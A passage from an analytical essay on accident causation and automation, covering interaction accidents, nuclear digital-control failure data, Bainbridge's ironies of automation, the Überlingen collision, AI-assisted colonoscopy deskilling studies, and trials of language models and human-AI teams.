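The third clerk follows Perrow in counting a faulty design as a failure. He finds a faulty design in every case, so he lists no accidents in the interaction column.

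The share of interaction accidents therefore ranges from none to all depending on the clerk's rule, though the clerks agree about what happened. The first clerk's rule identifies the accidents that perfect parts would have prevented on the day, while the second clerk's identifies the hazards that would have remained and that something else could have set off. People who call interaction accidents a curiosity usually have the first rule in mind. They have a point, because events in which investigators checked every part and found nothing wrong seem to be uncommon, and only Hatch among these four comes close. People who call interaction accidents a main danger are usually thinking of hazards like those the second clerk counts.

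Four events chosen because they are interesting can't show how common either kind is. For that we need counts.

### Deaths involving computers

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie surveyed fatal accidents in *Computer-related accidental death* (1994). According to an outline by the Korean blogger yabrielus (2018), MacKenzie began by defining every word of his title. Each definition affects how many deaths are counted. The definition of "accidental" has to distinguish a weapon that kills the wrong people from one that works as intended, and the definition of "related" has to specify how much a computer must contribute to a death for it to count.

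MacKenzie sorted the deaths into physical causes, software error and human-computer interaction, and divided the last into medical, military, air, robot-related and other industrial cases. Physical causes are mostly what Leveson would call component failures. Software errors could be component failures or not, because a program can be wrong by departing from its specification or by following a bad one.

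The human-computer interaction class includes the cases that matter most here, but mixes them with others. It covers a nurse who mistypes a dose, a pilot whose display misleads him, and presumably a worker who steps into the path of a robot that is moving exactly as programmed. The nurse made a slip, the pilot's display may have been badly designed, and the robot was correct by any test an engineer could run. The size of this class is therefore an upper limit on the number of accidents between correct machines and the people around them, and the true number may be far lower.

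The survey also deliberately omits injuries, near misses and ruined equipment, so it would count neither the Forsmark event nor the explosion at Milford Haven. It excludes deaths that didn't involve a computer too, so it can't give a share of all accidents. MacKenzie concluded that someone needed to collect such data systematically.

### Refineries

Perrow's theory, published in *Normal Accidents* in 1984, needed to be tested on systems he had not used to build it. *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) notes that there had been very few tests since then, and offers one. Wolf (2002), in *Normal accident theory validated*, studied 70 American refineries from 1993 to 1997. He compared plants within one industry, which avoids the circularity of Perrow's chart, where an industry's accident record may have influenced where Perrow placed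 it.

Wolf argued that a refinery's resources affect its coupling. This fits Perrow's definition of coupling, since spare staff, money and equipment are forms of slack. Wolf found a statistically significant relationship between resources and reliability (p = 0.01), treating accidental releases as a sign of poor reliability.

The paper's title claims more than this result can support. A refinery with money to spare can also buy better valves and replace them sooner, so an advocate of correct components would have predicted the same relationship. Telling the explanations apart would require sorting the releases by cause. The total counts releases from corroded pipes together with releases from interactions that nobody foresaw, and Perrow's theory is about the second kind.

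### Digital controls in nuclear plants

The nuclear industry keeps more thorough records than most. American plants must report significant failures and deviations to the NRC, and analysts have searched these reports for digital failures several times since the early 1990s. The NRC's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability* (June 2026), prepared by Idaho National Laboratory, adds a new search and restates the earlier ones, including studies by Brookhaven National Laboratory, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and the European Clearinghouse, which collects operating experience from nuclear plants.

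| Study | Period | Events kept | How the analysts sorted them |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC | 1990–93 | 79 | 30 software errors, 25 errors at the operators' interface, 15 electromagnetic interference, 9 random component failures |
| Later NRC report | 1990–93 | 62 | 27 software, 21 human interactions, 9 hardware, 5 electromagnetic interference |
| EPRI | 1987–2006 | 322 | 104 with a defect common to redundant equipment, 218 without |
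| Brookhaven | 2005–16 | 97 | 18 potential or confirmed common-cause failures, 79 others |
| European Clearinghouse | 2013–18 | 25 | By origin: design 35%, operation and maintenance 23%, requirements 16%, checking 13%, later changes 13% |
| Idaho | 2016–23 | 43 | 23 hardware, 20 software |

None of these schemes has a category for events in which every part worked. The Idaho analysts classified each event as either a hardware or a software failure, so an event with neither would probably never have entered the set. The table can still show how often parts wear out or break, which is the kind of failure people usually imagine perfect components would prevent.

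Surprisingly few events in the most recent period came from a component failing on its own. The Idaho analysts' percentages for hardware causes correspond to five events from ageing, wear or other trouble inside the component, or about 12% of all 43. Another eight came from design, manufacture or installation, seven from human error or poor procedures, one from the environment and two from other causes. The share was similar in 1990–93, when 9 of 79 events were random component failures.

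Of the 20 software events, nine came from design and modelling errors, five from incorrect logic, five from wrong settings, and one from an inadequate procedure. The five logic errors are the sort of mistake that proving a program correct can remove. Proof could also catch design and modelling errors where the program departed from its specification, but not those where the specification departed from the plant, and the classification does not separate the two. The wrong settings resemble the mistyped constant that caused the loss of the Titan rocket's satellite, since proof doesn't check the numbers that people later enter into a program.

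The closest measure of faulty specifications is the European figure of 16%. The European percentages can be produced exactly from 31 entries but not from 25 events, so the analysts probably assigned some events to more than one origin. They also selected events in which software played a significant part, keeping 25 of the 82 they first found. Some seem to be clear examples of interactions. At two reactors, an overloaded processor blanked the operators' screens. At another plant, a communication hub failed in a way that stopped the backup processor from taking over, and the turbine shut down.

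The search itself can also miss interactions. The Idaho analysts searched 1,580 reports for words such as "digital", "software", "computer" and "program", then read the 206 matches to find the 43. The operator's first notice about Hatch contains none of these words. The search would not have included that notice, because it covered the fuller reports that follow such notices and Hatch fell outside its years. But the notice shows how easily a report can describe what the pumps did without mentioning the computer that disrupted them.

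### Why the shares don't compare

The two NRC studies of 1990–93 covered the same plants in the same years. One counted 15 cases of electromagnetic interference, 19% of its total, and the other counted five, or 8%. The counts differ partly because the studies included different events and partly because they labelled events differently. When noise from a nearby motor upsets a processor, an analyst can blame the noise, the poor shielding, or the person who specified the shielding. In *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants*, Liu, Ma and Lane (2026) acknowledge that their borderline cases depended on judgement and that they report no measure of agreement between reviewers.

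The shares of failures involving hardware and software also vary with how serious the events are. Liu and colleagues found 636 digital failures between 1997 and 2023 in a second, broader industry database, which includes many events too minor to report to the NRC. Hardware was involved in 77% of these failures and software in 28%, with 31 events counted under both. Among the more serious events reported to the NRC, hardware accounted for 53%.

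The databases differ in period and search method, so the gap may mean little. But we have good reason to expect a gap, because backups and alarms stop most single failures, as Perrow and Cook both pointed out. Suppose a plant has 1,000 part failures and 20 bad interactions a year, and its defences stop 99% of the failures but only half of the interactions. Interactions are then about 2% of everything that goes wrong, but half of the 20 events that get through. A maintenance manager and an accident investigator at that plant could hold opposite opinions about interactions, even if both described their own records accurately.

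Unknown causes are a further obstacle. In the broader database, the cause was unknown for 433 of the 489 hardware events and 109 of the 178 software events. Liu and colleagues report that ageing was the most common known cause for hardware, but only 56 hardware events had a known cause. If ageing is easier to recognise than a strange interaction, the known cases will overstate how often ageing is to blame.

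EPRI's analysts warned that their data recorded failures and almost no successes. Plant staff reported that digital feedwater controls had greatly improved reliability, but the database included only the times such controls went wrong. When a good part, an alert operator or a well-placed interlock prevents an accident, the success goes unrecorded, so each school can claim successes that are missing from the data. MacKenzie's conclusions discuss a related problem, the self-negating prophecy, in which people believe warnings about dangerous computers and take care, so few die and the warnings look foolish.

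Perrow's prediction is even harder to disprove by counting accidents. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* points out that a record without a normal accident, however long, doesn't rule out a future one. If someone predicts only that one will happen eventually, without giving a rate, the record can't contradict them.

### A rising share may be good news

The last difficulty is arithmetic. If C is the number of component failure accidents in a year and I is the number of interaction accidents, then

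interaction share = I / (C + I)

The share goes up when I rises, but it also goes up when C falls. Suppose an industry has 90 component failure accidents and 10 interaction accidents a year, and engineers improve the parts while the interactions stay as they were:

| Component failures prevented | Component failure accidents | Interaction accidents | Total | Interaction share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
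| None | 90 | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| 50% | 45 | 10 | 55 | 18% |
| 90% | 9 | 10 | 19 | 53% |
| 99% | 0.9 | 10 | 10.9 | 92% |
| All | 0 | 10 | 10 | 100% |

By the fourth row, the industry has about a ninth of the accidents it started with, and nearly all of them are interaction accidents. A newcomer who read only the last column might wrongly think that automation had created a new danger. Now suppose that accidents from broken parts stay at their original number and interaction accidents double to 20. The share is 20 out of 110, or 18%, the same as in the second row, although total accidents have risen by 10% in this case and fallen by nearly half in the other. The share alone therefore doesn't show whether an industry is having more accidents or fewer.

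Similarly, digital failures rose fourfold as a share of the NRC's reports, from 1.37% in 2016 (five of 364) to 5.56% in 2023 (eight of 144). Even if the number of digital failures had stayed at five, their share would have reached 3.5% because plants reported fewer events of other kinds. The percentages alone therefore make the trend look much worse than it was. The increase from five to eight could easily be chance, and these reports count digital failures, not interaction accidents.

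EPRI's figures are also easy to misread. Of 49 failures in safety systems, 27 (55%) involved a defect common to redundant equipment, compared with 77 of 273 (28%) in other systems. Yet no such defect had disabled a whole safety system, and EPRI concluded that the other systems were more vulnerable. The share may be higher in safety systems because they had fewer ordinary failures. They also have more redundant channels, and a system with only one channel can't have a defect common to several.

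The table above shows why Leveson can be right that interactions dominate the accidents of a very reliable industry, while advocates of correct components are right that better parts made it safer. But the share of accidents that involve interactions doesn't show whether I is growing. That would take the number of interaction accidents per hour of operation or per demand on the system, and Liu and colleagues found that the nuclear databases do not consistently record demands, operating hours or even which device was involved. Whoever collects those figures could also have each event sorted twice, by the first clerk's rule to show how much perfect parts could have prevented, and by the second's to show how many hazards they would have left in place.

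## What does very reliable automation do to the people who supervise it?

The table of interaction shares is based on the assumption that engineers can improve a system's parts without changing its bad interactions. That may be optimistic, because operators stop many of those interactions, and they may get worse at it as better machines give them less practice.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how very reliable automation could affect the people who supervise it. It is mainly about process plants but includes some examples from aircraft cockpits.

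### The work that is left over

Designers often automate a plant because they consider its operators unreliable. Bainbridge pointed out that designers make mistakes too, and that they leave operators the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. The operators may end up with an arbitrary collection of jobs and little support for any of them. Most of these jobs involve watching the automatic system or taking over when it can't handle a situation.

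Taking over from a machine requires manual skill. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while beginners overshoot, correct, and overshoot again. Skills like these fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine make the adjustments may now perform like a beginner. Operators also tend to take over when something is wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

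Operators also need to know how the plant behaves. They retain this knowledge by using it and seeing the results, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. Operators must also know what the plant is doing now. Those who ran a process manually might come to the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who has to take over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

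Suppose a plant has five crews, and its automation needs someone to take over ten times a year. Each crew then gets real practice about twice a year. If engineers improve the automation until someone has to take over only once in ten years, each crew will do so about once in 50 years. If these events occur at random, someone who works there for 30 years has about a 55% chance of never having to take over. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

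People struggle to monitor automation that rarely goes wrong. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments that found that, after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention on a source where little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor the system, but then someone must notice if the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

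Even an attentive operator can't check a computer's decisions as it makes them, because engineers install the computer to decide faster than a person and take more into account. Operators can judge only whether the decisions look acceptable. But if human judgement wasn't good enough for the task in the first place, it's unclear whose decision should prevail when the operator and the computer disagree. Bainbridge thought the designers had given the operator "an impossible task".

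Her paper explains how automation can make the people who supervise it less capable, but it doesn't measure how many accidents result. Airliners became much safer as they became more automated, so any loss of pilots' skill did not cancel out the gains. Her argument is a reason to expect better machines to improve safety less than their reliability figures suggest.

### When the machine is never wrong

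Automation complacency means that people check a system less well because they have come to expect it to be right. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews evidence of a related problem among doctors who use AI to help with diagnosis. In small or non-randomised studies, doctors' accuracy in reading images fell sharply when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. Wrong advice misled even doctors trained in AI literacy.

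Complacency can cancel out an improvement in the machine. If a machine makes 1,000 errors a year and its operators catch 90% of them, 100 get through. Suppose engineers reduce the errors to 100 a year, and the operators respond by no longer checking the machine. All 100 errors then get through, as many as before. A perfect machine would remove a large part of Bainbridge's problem, because there would be no errors to catch.

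Deferring to a machine can be sensible even if the machine isn't perfect, so a supervisor who looks complacent may be using good judgement. Suppose a machine is wrong once in a million decisions, and its supervisor would be wrong once in a hundred on the same cases. Over a million decisions, the supervisor would disagree with the machine about 10,000 times and be right about once. If the supervisor always overruled the machine when they disagreed, there would be about 10,000 errors instead of one.

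This calculation applies only under the conditions in which the machine built its record. Outside them, even a machine that always meets its specification may need help, for example because its inputs are bad. Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. According to *Making Automation Work*, published soon afterwards in Communications of the ACM, ice may have blocked the tubes that measured the aircraft's speed. The aircraft reportedly signalled that its computers could no longer determine its speed and that the autopilot and automatic thrust had switched off. Handing over control is a reasonable response to missing data, but it may have left the pilots to fly by hand in a storm.

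Conditions can also go beyond what the machine was specified to handle even when every signal is accurate. This would have happened in the batch reactor if the gearbox oil really had been low. The operators then need to recognise that the machine's rules no longer fit, which is a different skill from spotting its errors. If the rules have always fitted before, the operators may have had no chance to learn that skill.

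A correct controller can even hide a problem. Suppose a tank develops a leak that grows by one litre a minute every hour, and an automatic valve opens wider to keep the level steady. If the valve can supply an extra 20 litres a minute, the level gauge will look normal for 20 hours. By then the leak will have reached 20 litres a minute, the valve will be fully open, and the level will start to fall. The controller will have worked as specified throughout. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems also monitor unusual movements in the things they control, which here would mean reporting that the valve was opening further every hour.

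People may also have to choose between a correct machine and conflicting instructions from another source. Two airliners collided in 2002 after one crew followed the machine and the other followed the conflicting instructions.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 was flying west from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board, 60 of them passengers. A Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying north from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at about 36,000 feet over southern Germany, and Zurich air traffic control was responsible for them.

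Each aircraft had a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). It first warns the crew about nearby traffic and then, if the danger grows, issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. The two systems coordinate their advisories, according to the aviation safety site SKYbrary, and that night they instructed one crew to climb and the other to descend.

Germany's air accident investigators reconstructed the last minute from the flight recorders, radar and radio recordings in BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004):

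| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Boeing crew to descend and the Tupolev crew to climb, as the Tupolev's pilot begins to descend |
| 34 | The Boeing's captain switches off the autopilot and begins to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction, and the Tupolev crew acknowledges it |
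| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing crew to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing crew reports its TCAS descent to Zurich |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev crew to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people died. The Boeing crew had obeyed TCAS and the Tupolev crew had obeyed the controller, so both aircraft descended.

The Tupolev's crew was paying attention. For more than a minute and a half before the first warning, they had been discussing an aircraft approaching from the left on their display. When TCAS issued a command to climb, a copilot who had no official function in the cockpit that night repeated it aloud. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. Six seconds after the TCAS command, the pilot at the controls pulled back slightly, and the descent stopped getting steeper. Then the controller repeated his instruction, and the pilot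 pushed forward again. The controller also told them that the traffic was at their two o'clock, to the right, when it was on their left. At the second TCAS command, the copilot again said that the instruction was to climb.

The altitudes suggest that either source of instructions alone would have been enough to prevent the collision. Both aircraft had descended about 1,100 feet when they met. If only one had descended and the other had stayed level, they would have passed about 1,100 feet apart. If the Tupolev had climbed while the Boeing descended, the gap would have been larger. The controller gave his instruction too late to preserve the prescribed separation but probably early enough to prevent the collision.

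BFU did not list a TCAS malfunction among the causes. In assume-guarantee terms, TCAS could guarantee to keep the aircraft apart only on the assumption that neither crew manoeuvred against its advisory, and nobody had made sure of that. BFU found that the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), national authorities, airlines and the TCAS manufacturer were incomplete and partly contradictory. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* adds that ambiguity in ICAO's rules had led national regulators and manufacturers to interpret them differently.

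The company that ran air traffic control had also weakened human supervision, because for years its managers let one controller work alone on quiet nights while the other rested. The Boeing's pilots regularly practised realistic full flights in a simulator as part of their crew training. None of the Tupolev's crew had done this kind of exercise, although all of them had had TCAS training except, as far as the report's personnel records show, the flight engineer.

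After the collision, BFU argued that the only acceptable procedure was for a crew to follow a resolution advisory at once and then tell the controller. Checking with the controller first could use up the time needed to avoid a collision, and TCAS makes sense only if crews everywhere comply. This rule settles whether TCAS or the controller takes priority, but each crew still has to remember it under pressure. A forum post by Squawk7777 (2013) reproduces Swiss investigators' findings on a June 2011 incident near Bern, in which two aircraft came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of each other. One crew had followed its TCAS advisories at first, but then followed the controller instead.

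### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Überlingen shows people failing to coordinate with a machine, but it doesn't show a machine eroding their skill. Colonoscopy offers a more direct test of that. During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that may turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

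*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. From then on, the tool was on for some days and off for others, in random order. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool's introduction and in the three months after. The 19 doctors were highly experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

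The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) before they had the tool, and in 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards, on days when they worked without it. The fall of 6.0 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

It is much less certain that AI caused the fall. The random assignment of days allows a fair comparison between AI and no AI in the later period, but not between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, partway through the second period. The centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas. The doctors may also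 have had less time for each colonoscopy, but the study has no data on how long they spent looking.

The later colonoscopies done with AI strengthen this doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, compared with 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies done without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with the unaided performance of doctors after AI had already lowered that performance. But a change in patients or workload would explain why both later detection rates, with and without AI, were lower.

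The centres that started with the highest detection rates also had the largest drops. At one, the rate fell by 12.1 percentage points from 39.7%. Doctors at these centres may have had more skill to lose, or their rates may have been unusually high for the first three months and then returned to normal. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility. The doctors in the study still found about as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before.

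If AI was responsible, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. These doctors had practiced for nearly 28 years on average, and three months seems unlikely to have erased much of what they knew. More plausibly, they had begun to rely on the marks on the screen and searched less carefully when there were none. Budzyń and colleagues also think that doctors may become less focused, and they cite an experiment in which people moved their eyes less during colonoscopy with AI. If so, doctors need a reason to look carefully rather than practice to restore a lost skill.

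A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They recorded how often a doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres, which doesn't require a laboratory to examine the tissue:

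| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse at the end than at the beginning. The inexperienced doctors' final figure was higher, but the difference almost vanished once the analysis accounted for which doctor did each colonoscopy, so it doesn't show that they had learned from the AI.

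The trial does not refute the Polish result. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days and with it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. An effect on attention could easily disappear once people know they will no longer have AI to help them. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it. They may have paid little attention to it, and people are unlikely to come to depend on a tool they ignore. The result for them is also imprecise, since its confidence interval allows for a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. Among the inexperienced doctors, improvement over nearly two years could have hidden some loss, and several did only a few colonoscopies in the last phase.

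Other studies are more encouraging but have similar weaknesses. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline, though the doctors may have improved over such a long period anyway. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who had learned with AI later performed better, but it studied only six doctors. Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm doesn't establish how large or lasting any effect is, and the same seems true of the more encouraging evidence.

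Even if AI caused the entire fall in the Polish doctors' detection rate, patients might still benefit overall. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If AI adds 8.1 points when doctors use it and lowers their rate by 6.0 points when they don't, it raises the overall detection rate once they use it in more than 43% of colonoscopies. But if those trials compared AI with doctors whose unaided rate had already fallen by 6.0 points, the real gain is only 2.1 points and the threshold rises to 74%. The fall in doctors' unaided detection rate would not matter to patients if the detector were always right and always available.

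### Practice without the machine

The obvious remedy is to keep people in practice. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short part of each shift, or using simulators if that wasn't possible. Operators can learn how a process behaves on a simple simulator, but they need a realistic one to develop fast and accurate reactions. Communications of the ACM also recommends regular sessions in which pilots and train operators turn off the automation.

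Operators who practise on the real system add errors, and they add more as the automation improves. If people make ten times as many errors as the automation, running the plant by hand for 1% of the time increases routine errors by about 9%. If the automation makes no errors, every routine error comes from the practice sessions. Practising on a simulator avoids these errors, but its designers can't program in faults that nobody has foreseen. Bainbridge therefore wanted training to teach general problem-solving strategies, and thought it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence.

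After the AI arrived, the Polish doctors still did nearly half of the colonoscopies in the study without it, but their detection rate in those procedures fell. If the AI caused the decline, that much practice wasn't enough to maintain their skill. Managers could try to keep people alert by making the machine fail on purpose, but Bainbridge warned that operators would then stop trusting it.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) objects to the aim behind many of these remedies. It argues that training, procedures, design and automation all treat variation in how people work as a liability, although few of those measures would succeed without it. This is persuasive for situations that no procedure covers, as in Cook's account of how operators keep faulty systems running. But in the Überlingen collision, each crew's response was safe only if it fitted the other's, so the crews needed to be predictable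 more than resourceful.

### Displays that show what the machine assumes

A supervisor who can't check a machine's calculations may still be able to check its assumptions. In the batch reactor, a display could have shown the operators that the computer was keeping the cooling water flow low because of a gearbox signal. They would then have known that the cooling water was more urgent than the gearbox. At Three Mile Island, a label explaining that the light showed only the command sent to the valve would at least have warned the crew not to infer the valve's position from it.

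The controller in Zurich lacked this kind of information too. The first report to his centre of any TCAS advisory came 13 seconds before the collision. If his screen had shown both advisories as soon as TCAS issued them, he would have had seven seconds to notice the conflict before he repeated his instruction.

Such displays are useful only if people look at them. Bainbridge expected that operators would not watch a screen if the computer behind it almost never failed. A better display would stay quiet while the machine's assumptions hold and alert operators when one fails, though a plant with hundreds of assumptions could then produce another flood of alarms. Engineers also have to know the assumptions and be able to measure whether they hold. Nobody would have displayed the assumption that it was safe to freeze the reactor's controls at any stage of a batch, because nobody had realised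 that the computer depended on it.

Bainbridge argued that if people are to follow a computer's decision in detail, the computer must reach it by a method and at a speed they can follow, even if another method would be technically better. Designers may therefore have to give up some performance to keep a human check, and the check has to catch enough errors to justify the loss.

### Taking people out altogether

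Designers can avoid these problems by giving the whole task to the machine. Bainbridge accepted this for the fastest emergencies. If a failure develops within a few seconds and without warning, an operator can't help, so the response must be automatic and reliable. She wrote that engineers shouldn't build the process if they can't provide such a response and the possible harm is unacceptable. When a shutdown is simple and cheap, a machine can carry that out too. Operators can realistically help only if they have several minutes to work out what is happening or a well-practised response that gains them time.

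TCAS falls awkwardly between the two. If pilots must obey every resolution advisory immediately, they are only passing a command from one machine to another. Bainbridge thought that in such cases the computer could just as well operate a more reliable device. If the autopilot had carried out the advisory itself, the pilots would never have had to choose between TCAS and the controller. The case for keeping the pilots is that they may know about something TCAS doesn't take into account, such as damage to the aircraft. But the rule has to specify when that knowledge justifies disobedience, and leave them enough time to act on it.

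A machine doesn't have to be perfect to work without human supervision. Sánchez describes a trial of an AI system that screened 900 people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist checking its readings. It recognised 87.2% of those who had the disease, so it missed about one in eight. Health authorities can still decide whether that is good enough, because the figure measures how the system performs as it would be used, without a doctor to catch its misses.

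Removing the human role makes sense if the machine can reach a safe state by itself, even after losing some of its inputs, and if there is a fixed rule for conflicts with other machines or people. Paris Métro line 14 comes close, because a train can usually stop when conditions are uncertain. Designers who remove people from normal operation can't reasonably count on them for every emergency the design leaves out, because those people will have had no chance to learn the skills they need.

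Even with full automation, people still have to maintain the machine, change it and decide what it should do. Designers must also plan for every problem an operator might have solved by improvising. At Forsmark, for example, staff had to restore power by hand. To automate that step, a designer would have had to foresee that the diesel generators' speed sensors would lose power along with the equipment the generators were meant to power. But a designer who foresaw that would have connected the sensors to a different supply.

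## Do AI components change the answer?

The reactor computer and the Mars Polar Lander's software each had a specification, so engineers could check afterwards whether the software had met it. A large language model, a program that learns to write from vast amounts of text, has no specification that covers everything people ask of it. These models also make mistakes on tasks whose answers are easy to check. In the 2026 study by Nogueira and colleagues, about 12% of the results from single programs written by language models were not fully correct.

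For many other tasks, people first have to decide what counts as correct, and they can choose badly. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that helped allocate care to high-risk patients in the United States. Its developers used the cost of patients' care as a stand-in for how ill they were. But Black patients there spend far less on care than other patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. A model that predicted costs perfectly would also have underestimated them. The firefighting alarm in Kletz's book had a similar flaw, since it measured pressure when the staff needed to know about water.

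### Medical advice from a chatbot

Doctors can set a standard for medical advice by agreeing on the answers in advance. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, did this for a randomised trial of 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common illnesses and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions relevant to each.

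Participants imagined that they were the patient, chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice. Three groups could each consult one language model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Each group gave 600 responses.

When the models answered alone from the full scenario, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. In every group that used a model, participants named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the groups that used a model, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher than theirs.

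The conversations show where the information went missing:

| Model | Named a relevant condition when alone | Mentioned one to the participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Some of the loss happened because participants left out symptoms. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made errors. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

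More of the loss came after the model had mentioned a right answer. Models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were barely better than chance at picking out the right suggestions.

A rough calculation shows how little a perfect score on the full scenarios would have changed. On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in conversation about 72% as often as they named one alone, and participants' final answers contained one at most half as often as the conversations did:

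0.949 × 0.72 × 0.50 ≈ 0.34

If the models had named a relevant condition every time they saw the full scenario, and nothing else had changed, the result would have been 0.36. The steps aren't fully separate, because participants could also think of conditions themselves. But almost all of the room for improvement was in the exchange between the model and the person.

The trial by Bean and colleagues is poor evidence about what today's models do for patients. They collected their data between August and October 2024, and models have improved a great deal since. A newer model might ask better questions and clearly recommend one course of action, which would reduce both losses. The participants were also not ill, and people with real symptoms may describe them more fully or more anxiously.

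The study by Bean and colleagues is better evidence about testing. On medical exam questions that matched the scenarios, the models sometimes scored above 80% where participants using them scored below 20%. The study also replaced the participants with language models that played the patient. The simulated patients named relevant conditions in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, and they did poorly on different scenarios. A developer who had tested the model alone, and then with simulated users, would still have misjudged how well real users would do with it.

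### People and AI together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured how well people, an AI system, and the two together performed the same task. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

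The result depended heavily on which was better. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than leaving the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one set of experiments:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
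| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

If people and the AI had made their errors independently, at least one would have been right on 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds. People came fairly close to that limit with the birds, because they knew enough to recognise many of the AI's mistakes. With the reviews, their own judgement was little better than chance, and they overruled the AI in the wrong cases. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest this explanation, but the experiments did not test it directly.

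In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Organisations usually use the same arrangement when they add human oversight to an AI system. It tends to reduce accuracy when the AI's judgement is better than the person's, and if the AI were always correct, the person would be wrong every time they overruled it. But these experiments measured average performance, so they don't show how much a supervisor helps in the rare case when the AI meets conditions that nobody tested.

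The pattern has persisted with newer systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier analysis for generative AI, which writes text or produces images, using 420 papers that hardly overlap with the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few of the experiments tested the AI by itself. AI agents also searched for, read and coded the papers, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

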